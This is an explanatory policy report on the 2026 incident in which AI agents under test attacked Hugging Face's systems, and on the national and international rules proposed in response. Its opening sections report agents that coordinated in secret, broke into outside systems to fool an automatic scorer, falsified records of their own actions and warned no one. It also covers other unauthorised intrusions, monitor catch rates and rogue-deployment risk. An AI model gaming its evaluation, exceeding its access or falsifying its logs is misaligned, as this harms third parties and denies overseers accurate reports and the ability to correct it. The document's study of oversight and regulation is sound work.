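In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the computers of Hugging Face. The attack prompted Amodei's warning of a botnet within 6 to 12 months. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concentrates on 7 to 13 July.

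OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, each meant to work alone. It had unintentionally given many of them tasks that were impossible under the rules, and these agents in particular looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Their written reasoning shows they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. Of the 533 agents active on their message board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined in. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an online explainer, adds that METR found no sign that any agent had tried to warn a human.

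Dubach (2026) reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database, computing clusters and some code repositories. Hugging Face recovered traces of about 17,600 actions and found no unauthorised change in any software it had shipped. Dubach cautions that this does not prove that the agents could not have made such changes, or that they reached nothing else.

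The incident is strong evidence of misaligned behaviour, because hundreds of agents broke a rule they understood, and no human had told them to. It is weaker evidence of how far such agents would go. They were trying to get a passing score, and the investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The evidence on whether agents resist correction is mixed. At least a fifth of the agents studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% falsified some entries. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents meant to deceive the scorer, not people. The investigators found only small, obvious fakes, but could not rule out having missed better ones. OpenAI has also said that agents had been using unapproved message boards during training since May, so for weeks its staff either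 missed this behaviour or failed to stop it. The attack was a poor test of whether agents would resist a shutdown, because it faded after many of the runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified, and after the agents had found little they could use.

The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. This gave them their own problem of control. They did not catch the model lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

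Both companies kept operating and investigated what had happened, so nobody lost control for good. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, wrote that the agents "escaped [OpenAI's] control", which may be accurate under the European code's loose test. The incident looks like a "deviation" in the bands that Stix and colleagues use.

The attack also exposes a weakness in rules that apply only when a company releases a model. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release. The harm occurred during testing, so requiring a licence for release would not have prevented it.

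### Can today's systems resist correction?

OpenAI was not the only company with such incidents. METR's president described industry-wide patterns to a US Senate subcommittee in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

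Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. These are weaker evidence of misalignment, because the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They are more useful as evidence about oversight, because Anthropic's first search missed the fourth case, which dated from January, and the company found it only in August. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

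None of these cases shows a model defeating an attempt to stop it. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) writes that current systems still seem relatively bad at hiding what they do, and that the recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning and logs. In an OpenAI case he links to, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. The intervention worked, but two and a half hours is a long time for an agent that works at machine speed. Rein worries that monitoring helps only while the agents cannot tamper with it.

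METR examined this ability more directly, with the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk of "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run without their developer's knowledge or permission. According to URIBurner's summary in *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), the main finding was that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal rogue deployment, but not to make it highly robust. In artificial scenarios, monitors caught more than 80% of the misbehaviour. METR did not assess indirect ways of undermining human control, so its findings are little help in judging gradual disempowerment.

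Whether an 80% catch rate is good enough depends on whether people can undo what the monitor misses. If agents make ten independent attempts at something forbidden, the chance that the monitor misses all ten is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, so people would almost certainly learn that something was wrong. That is enough if they can repair the damage. But the chance that the monitor misses at least one attempt is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, so it would very probably fail if a single success did permanent damage. Real attempts would not be independent, because copies of one model are likely to find the same blind spot, so a run of undetected attempts is more likely than this calculation implies.

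### A low risk that depends on weak models

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, and Anthropic expects its safeguards to deal with most of both. However, as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out, the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

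METR reviewed that assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

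The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

Their conclusion is reassuring about July 2026, but it may not hold for long. The risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Alignment training might have offered some reassurance about stronger models too, but limited ability will stop being a reason as models improve, and nobody knows exactly how much more they can improve before the risk is no longer low. In June, METR (2026) judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But the model did so well on METR's hardest software tasks that the tests could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies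 could change suddenly as models grow.

### What scientists agree on

Scientists agree more about what a loss of control would require than about how likely it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that current systems "lack the capabilities" to cause a loss of control but are improving in the relevant areas. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and resisting shutdown among those capabilities, and says that experts' views on the likelihood vary widely.

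That assessment dates from February, before the attack on Hugging Face. The attack makes it much harder to argue that AI systems have no tendency to act against their developers' wishes, and it shows that agents can keep up a joint project for days. Access proved easy to get, partly because of the testers' mistakes. Of the report's three conditions for a sudden loss of control, ability is therefore the one whose absence still offers the most protection, and AI companies are working hard to increase it. This is a reason to think the point of no return may be closer than it seemed in February, but it isn't enough to estimate how many months remain.

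Irreversibility is the hardest of the three claims to test, because proving it by experiment would mean causing the disaster. During an emergency, people might not know whether they had lost control permanently or could still regain it at extreme cost, a distinction Gruetzemacher uses.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Rules based on limited evidence may be useless or harmful, but waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed. Waiting is most dangerous if control would be lost abruptly, because conclusive evidence might arrive at the same time as the loss. If control would be lost gradually, evidence would appear early but be easy to dismiss as one bad year for wages or one more government office that no longer needs staff. Waiting is least dangerous if AI is a normal technology, but even then Kapoor and colleagues would not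 wait, because institutions also take years to become resilient.

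## What can one country require of AI developers?

A government can regulate the AI companies that operate in its territory without waiting for conclusive evidence or an international agreement. It can require licences, tests, audits and incident reports, make companies liable for harm, and block a model. How much each measure helps depends on the stage at which it applies. A rule that applies only from public release would not have covered the prototype that attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) noted in August that, according to critics, many earlier proposals overlook internal deployment, in which a company uses its own unreleased model.

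### What each instrument can interrupt

| Instrument | When it acts | What it could interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to train | Before the model exists | The creation of a system able to resist correction |
| Licence to release | Before the public gets access | The release of a highly autonomous or easily misused system |
| Required tests | After training, before use | The use of a model with detectable dangerous abilities |
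| Audit | At intervals | The decay of a company's safeguards |
| Incident report | After a failure | A repeat of the failure, there or at another company |
| Liability | After harm, though fear of it acts earlier | Reckless choices by a company that expects to pay for them |
| Power to block | At any time, if it covers internal models | An imminent release or a failure in progress |

A licence to train applies earliest and is the hardest to design, because officials have to judge a model that nobody has built. Training compute, the number of calculations (FLOP) used to train a model, is the usual proxy for danger. A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. If they halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take a tenth of that in a little over three years and fall below the threshold. Officials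 deciding on a licence to release can examine the finished model, but by then the company may have used it for months. Participants in the Millennium Project's Delphi survey wanted developers to prove safety before getting a licence, but nobody can yet prove that a general system is safe.

Lawmakers can require tests before internal use as well as before release. The results may still mislead, since models can often recognise a test. Testing can also be dangerous, as the Hugging Face attack showed. A testing law therefore needs isolation rules, such as keeping the test computers off the internet, as well as a list of abilities to measure.

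An auditor examines the company more than the model, for example by checking whether the company's monitors work and whether anyone acts on the alerts. Audits suit safeguards that change slowly, but AI changes quickly. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grows 3.3-fold between one annual audit and the next. At the faster rate seen in recent data, it grows tenfold. An auditor who approved a company's monitoring in January may have approved it for much weaker models than the company runs in December.

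Incident reports help most if early failures are smaller versions of later ones, because other companies can then fix the same fault in time. Reporting can fail because a company reports late or because it doesn't notice the incident, and both happened in 2026. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, writes that an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. A strict deadline would have helped in that case, but not when the company's agents got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, because OpenAI did not notice those intrusions. Transluce, an independent laboratory, found them.

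Liability encourages a company to prevent damage it expects to pay for, but it works worst for the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth $200 billion runs a 1% risk of doing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $2 billion because it cannot lose more than it is worth. So it has a financial reason to spend up to $2 billion on prevention, even though spending up to $20 billion would be worthwhile for society. After a permanent loss of control, there might be no court to sue in. Liability is better suited to repairable accidents, and a legal advocacy group has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under California's anti-hacking law.

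Officials with the power to block can stop a failure that has already begun, but only if they hear about it in time, so that power depends on the tests and reports.

None of these instruments does much against gradual disempowerment, because people can hand over more and more decisions to models that pass every test.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and a report when they release a new frontier model. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It also protects employees who report safety concerns.

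Unlike a release licence, SB 53 also deals with internal use. A developer's framework must cover the risk that a model gets around oversight inside the company. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries give officials information before release, but the officials have no power to stop the model.

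The reporting duty is narrower than it sounds. A "critical safety incident" is, roughly, one of four things:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- a loss of control kills or injures somebody
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

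The Hugging Face attack probably does not qualify. Nobody was hurt, and in the cases outside investigators saw, the agents meant to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people. A state lawyer could argue that the agents' tampering with records fits the fourth category, but a company could argue the opposite in good faith. A law intended to catch warning signs should probably make clear whether it covers this one.

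New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has opened registration for large developers. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that companies with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), but the audits don't start until 2028. By then, the periods Amodei gave for a botnet and Legg gave for Minimal AGI will have ended.

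### The European Union and China

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition. It must also test the model, including by having people attack it, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that neglect them. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

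| Law | Models or companies covered | Incident report due | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP; main duties above $500 million in revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ FLOP (presumed) | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

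For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a single California fine is at most $1 million, or 0.005% of that revenue. The largest European fine would be $600 million, or 3%. The American laws rely more on publicity and the risk of further lawsuits than on fines.

The EU's AI Act is weakest on the internal use of models. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and its recitals exempt models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. Signatories to the EU's code of practice agree to assess risks, including loss of control, throughout a model's life. But a prototype that a company never means to sell, like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, would probably fall outside the Act.

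China comes closest to requiring a license before release. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, companies offering services to the public that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. The Measures set no compute threshold. Officials can order a company to correct or suspend a service, but most other penalties come from older laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law.

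The Chinese assessment mostly covers content. Companies test a model with a large bank of questions on matters such as political content, discrimination and privacy, which would reveal little about whether it could evade shutdown. A non-binding national framework from September 2025 does discuss loss of control. The Interim Measures expressly exclude organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a Chinese company could automate its own research with an unreleased model without triggering the assessment.

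### Blocking models without a licensing law

The US federal government has no licensing law for AI, but it still stopped models in 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. The order lets the National Security Agency decide which systems count as "covered frontier models" and sets up a voluntary review before public release (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). It expressly rules out using the order to create a mandatory licence.

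Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed both from public use. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the government had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to a licensing regime that is "voluntary" in name only. The Center, a progressive think tank critical of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

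The Center objects to who holds the power and how they hold it. The administration finished its framework for frontier models in August but did not publish it. The Center warns that officials could, in principle, secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election, or delay one company's release while letting a rival go ahead. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override.

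The episode is good evidence that a government can block a model within days, but poor evidence that it will block the right one, since outsiders cannot see the standard. According to Fortune, the companies' own staff would have only limited access to the model during a reported 30-day review. The review would therefore interrupt internal deployment for those 30 days, but it would not cover the weeks or months in which staff had used the model before the company submitted it.

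### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the White House lunch that day, but Microsoft is not among the six. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term the same day, and Görgen points out that the order gives it the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence.

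Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
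3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Separately, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own standards body since July, to launch by early 2027. Görgen notes that nobody has said whether the two efforts will merge.

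The accord's controls apply during training, earlier than most of the laws take effect, so a company that followed it would have been monitoring the prototype that attacked Hugging Face. But the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation.

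Görgen objects that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. Zuckerberg explained that the committee in the fourth layer belongs to each company's own board. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that break the agreement but did not specify them. Trump said the Justice Department and the FBI would handle any regulatory matters, but under the accord they do not receive the auditors' findings either.

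A recent case supports the objection. The *New York Times*, which Görgen cites, reported that months before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI employees warned management that the company was not adequately monitoring new models during tests. Managers told them the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. The accord would have added an auditor and a board committee to hear such a warning, and that might have been enough. But if the board had also put the schedule first, the accord would not have required the company to tell anyone outside it.

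The accord's defenders see the companies' acceptance of responsibility as its achievement. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump praised "tremendous self-policing" and that his adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president defended working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The text also allows the measures to be made law later. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start".

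The best argument for the accord is its speed. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed on deadlines, in early December, with the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. Illinois will not require an audit until 2028, so auditors hired under the accord could start about a year before any the state requires.

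However, the companies set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive no findings for a year and still keep its promise. The companies also did not commit to sending the results to the task force, so Görgen's objection still applies. The task force could address much of it by asking to see the reports.

### The Future of Life Institute's four demands

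Five days before the signing, the Future of Life Institute had asked for nearly the opposite. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, wrote as the institute's head that every country must immediately introduce four measures:

- licences that force companies to guarantee that systems are controllable and safe, before development and again before release
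- liability for AI companies, with criminal liability for executives if their systems cause significant harm
- a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement
- exclusion from the market for companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements

Aguirre argues that AI companies cannot be trusted to regulate themselves because they have "already lost control of their products". The case for compulsory rules doesn't depend on this claim, which is true only in the loosest sense. OpenAI's slow report to Australia is reason enough to doubt a voluntary system.

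The proposed licence would require a "guarantee", which the UN's scientific panel could not find for AI agents. If regulators took the word literally, they could not license any capable agent, and the requirement would amount to a ban. Aguirre may welcome that for the most dangerous systems, but he also wants AI that makes discoveries and cures diseases, and regulators would need a lower standard of proof to approve it. A maximum acceptable risk would be easier to administer, though someone would have to set it.

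Criminal liability partly makes up for the weakness of fines, because an executive can go to prison even if the company is bankrupt, but it still applies only after harm has occurred. Of the demands, a halt to recursive self-improvement is aimed most directly at an abrupt loss of control. It has to apply inside companies, because that is where AI does AI research. To enforce it, a government would have to distinguish an engineer who uses an AI assistant from an AI system that designs its successor, and much current work falls between the two.

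Exclusion from the market is the easiest measure to enforce, and the EU and China already have versions of it. A country or bloc with a large market can use it to influence companies based abroad. However, a company could still run a dangerous model on its own computers in its home country.

### Bills before Congress

In mid-September, Roll Call reported in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) that Congress had no consensus and the president opposed regulation. A day earlier, Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that dozens of AI bills were pending. By early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous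 models.

| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, from both parties | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Lori Trahan, Democrat |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Condition for release | Model meets government safety standards | Government approves each model | No binding federal standards |

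Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would require testing before internal deployment as well as before release, which would close the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The regulator could set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated research. This power comes close to the Future of Life Institute's third demand, although officials would decide whether to use it.

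Proposals in Congress have moved away from overriding state AI laws. A House draft in June would have overridden them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a September Senate draft that combined a similar override with a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws, so California's reporting duties and the Illinois audits would remain.

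Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October. The draft would let the government act against a model only when at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. The figures resemble those in California's definition of catastrophic risk, but California uses them to decide what companies must write about. They are much more demanding as a condition for blocking a model, because officials would have to show in advance that a disaster of that size was possible, and damage as slight as that at Hugging Face would not qualify.

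Time is short for all of these bills. Any bill that has not passed when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, including the original U.S. House *FRONTIER Act*, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control the next Congress, but to enact a bill they would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after becoming law. If it became law in January 2027, that would be July 2028, three months before the start of the period in which Hassabis expects AGI. The power to issue emergency halting orders would apply almost immediately.

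## What would an international AI institution do?

Even a strict American law would not bind a Chinese laboratory that never sold a model in the US, and AI agents that escape from a test in one country can attack computers in another. Many governments and researchers therefore also want an international institution. Some want a committee of scientists who write reports, and others want an agency whose inspectors can enter a data centre.

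### Six functions and their usual models

| Function | Usual model | What an AI body would do |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Give all governments the same account of the evidence |
| Standards | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Agree on common tests and on what counts as an incident |
| Certification of national licensing | ICAO's audits of governments | Check that each country's regulator does its job |
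| Inspection | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Look for forbidden work in companies and data centres |
| Emergency convening | UN Security Council, the closest there is | Bring governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold |
| Joint research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Pool money and computing power |

The IPCC's authors review published research, and governments then approve the summary line by line, which makes the findings hard for them to disown later. A full assessment takes five to seven years, which is tolerable for the climate but too slow for AI. The UN's scientific panel found in July that the complexity of the tasks AI can do was doubling every four to seven months, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). Even at the slower rate, that complexity would grow more than a thousandfold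 during a six-year assessment. Climate scientists can also take their own measurements, whereas much of the best evidence about frontier models is held by a few companies.

Members of the International Civil Aviation Organization agree on safety standards, and its auditors check national aviation authorities rather than airlines. If a country's oversight is poor, other countries can refuse to let its airlines land. An AI body could certify national licensing systems in the same way and leave the licensing to governments. But refusing entry would be a weaker penalty for AI, because an AI agent can do damage in a country that hasn't approved it, and a company that only uses its model internally doesn't need foreign permission. Aviation standards also draw on decades of crash investigations, while nobody yet knows which tests would show that an AI agent is safe.

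The IAEA's inspectors account for nuclear material, and its board can refer a country to the Security Council. The accounting works partly because uranium is a physical substance that inspectors can weigh, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them. The analogy is even weaker politically, because the nuclear non-proliferation treaty lets five countries keep their weapons, and the IAEA inspects only what those five volunteer. An AI treaty modelled on it would exempt the US and China, the two countries that most need inspecting. Inspectors also cannot stop a determined government. North Korea expelled them at the end of 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

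The Security Council can meet within hours and bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. If an American company's model crossed a threshold, the US could block the response. Someone would also have to tell the Council about it, and the company might have known for months by then.

CERN's members pooled their money to build particle accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. French president Emmanuel Macron proposed something similar for AI at the General Assembly in September 2026. According to 정 (2026), in *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*, he wants countries to pool funds and computing power to build an advanced open-source model, so that nobody has to depend on the US or China. However, CERN had no commercial rivals and can safely publish its results, whereas users could strip the safeguards from an open frontier model. A joint laboratory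 would also add a competitor to the race unless its members gave up their own projects.

Christoph (2024), in *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)*, proposes one UN body that would combine most of these functions. It would enforce a global moratorium on unauthorised AGI development, coordinate an international research programme, and oversee how countries deploy AGI and share its benefits. He expects the body to take five to seven years to become fully operational, so if work began in January 2027, it would be ready between 2032 and 2034.

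A treaty that defines AGI development with fixed numbers can quickly go out of date. One threshold in Christoph's definition is a training run of more than 1,000 petaflop-days, or about 8.6 × 10²² FLOP. That is less than a thousandth of California's threshold, and OpenAI's GPT-3 exceeded it in 2020. A treaty would do better to let a technical committee set and update such numbers.

### What the 2025 expert panel asked for

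The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly is made up of former Assembly presidents, who have prestige but no power over member states. At their 2024 meeting in Seoul, they called for a panel on AGI because they thought earlier international work had dealt mostly with narrower AI. *Governance of the transition to AGI* (David Wood's blog, dw2, 2025) lists the panel's members, none of whom came from Africa. Glenn was the chair, and the others were Renan Araujo (Brazil), Yoshua Bengio (Canada), Joon Ho Kwak (South Korea), Lan Xue (China), Stuart Russell (UK and US), Jaan Tallinn (Estonia), Mariana Todorova (Bulgaria) and José Jaime Villalobos (Costa Rica).

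The panel argued that many forms of AGI could emerge before the end of the decade and that national and international governance would take years to build. It listed six things that could go wrong if the UN did nothing:

- people lose reliable oversight of AI and cannot get it back
- states or terrorists use AGI to build weapons of mass destruction
- attackers use it against power grids, banks and other critical systems
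- a few countries or companies gain enormous wealth and power
- AGI systems develop their own goals and threaten human survival
- humanity misses the benefits of well-managed AGI, such as cures for diseases

Only the first and fifth clearly involve a point of no return. The second, third and fourth could happen while people had full control of every AI system, so they are reasons for rules but don't set a strict deadline. The last could also be an argument against the panel, since someone who expects AGI to cure cancer has a reason to oppose anything that delays it.

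The panel wanted a special session of the General Assembly to consider four further measures. It asked for a study of whether an agency was feasible, "ideally in an expedited process", rather than for the agency itself. It mentioned the IAEA as a possible model but considered AGI far more complex to govern than nuclear energy.

| The panel's request | Purpose | Closest thing at the UN by November 2026 |
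|---|---|---|
| Special session on AGI | Get every government to discuss it | A general dialogue on AI governance, first held in July 2026 |
| Global AGI observatory | Track research and warn governments early | A scientific panel on AI |
| Certification system | Certify that AGI is secure and trustworthy | Nothing apparent |
| Framework convention | Set risk tiers and red lines, with flexible protocols | Nothing apparent |
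| Feasibility study for an agency | Find out whether an AGI agency could work | Some leaders asking members to "explore" an institution |

The General Assembly does not appear to have granted any of the five requests. The panel submitted its report to the Assembly's president, and by November 2025 the Millennium Project could cite briefings at UN side events and a dinner with the president. The Assembly did create the scientific panel and the dialogue in the table in August 2025, but both came out of the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, before Glenn's panel reported. Wood doubted that the Assembly would ever give AGI enough attention, and so far it has not.

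### The scientific panel's warning

The scientific panel has been more active than the Assembly. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, says that the panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and that the UN does not review or approve their findings. This lets them work much faster than the IPCC, but governments can more easily ignore findings they never approved.

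On 21 September, about ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, the panel published a brief on it. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said three conditions researchers had long warned about had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". These conditions are much the same as the tendency, ability and access described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The panel thought the companies had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more worried that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It concluded that the traditional way of safeguarding AI was "unravelling".

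The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was or when it might happen, so its warning doesn't help set a deadline. But its summary of the brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* gives a good reason for an international body, which is that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Suppose a new fault causes 30 incidents a year, spread evenly over 15 countries. Each country would see only two and might put them down to bad luck, but anyone with access to a shared register would see all 30.

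The panel could not build such a register itself because it has no power to demand data. For the brief, it relied on published research, METR's investigation, and disclosures from OpenAI and Hugging Face. Its mandate excludes military AI. The panel also cannot tell governments what to do under that mandate, so it described practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options without recommending any.

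Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated a company's failure as a technical mystery. They argue that OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced the rules weakly, so anyone should have expected what the agents did. They think liability for corporate misbehaviour is reason enough to act, without relying on contested claims about human extinction. They also criticise the panel for not being open about how it works.

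The critics are right that OpenAI's choices caused the incident, and the panel partly agrees. But if agents predictably cheat when a task is impossible, that is worth knowing whoever is to blame, because other companies will also set impossible tasks by accident. Liability also works worst for the largest disasters. The critics' complaint about transparency is harder to answer. A panel that cannot make recommendations still has influence through the cases it chooses, and outsiders should be able to see how it chose this one.

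### The Call for Control

Also on 21 September, Finland and Norway led a group of leaders who issued the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and give evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
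2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

Aguirre counts 22 signatory countries. The Finnish president's page listed 22 names on 21 September, but they represented only 20 countries, because two were Finnish and one was Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission. Leaders of other countries could still sign. The 20 included Germany, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but none of the five permanent members of the Security Council.

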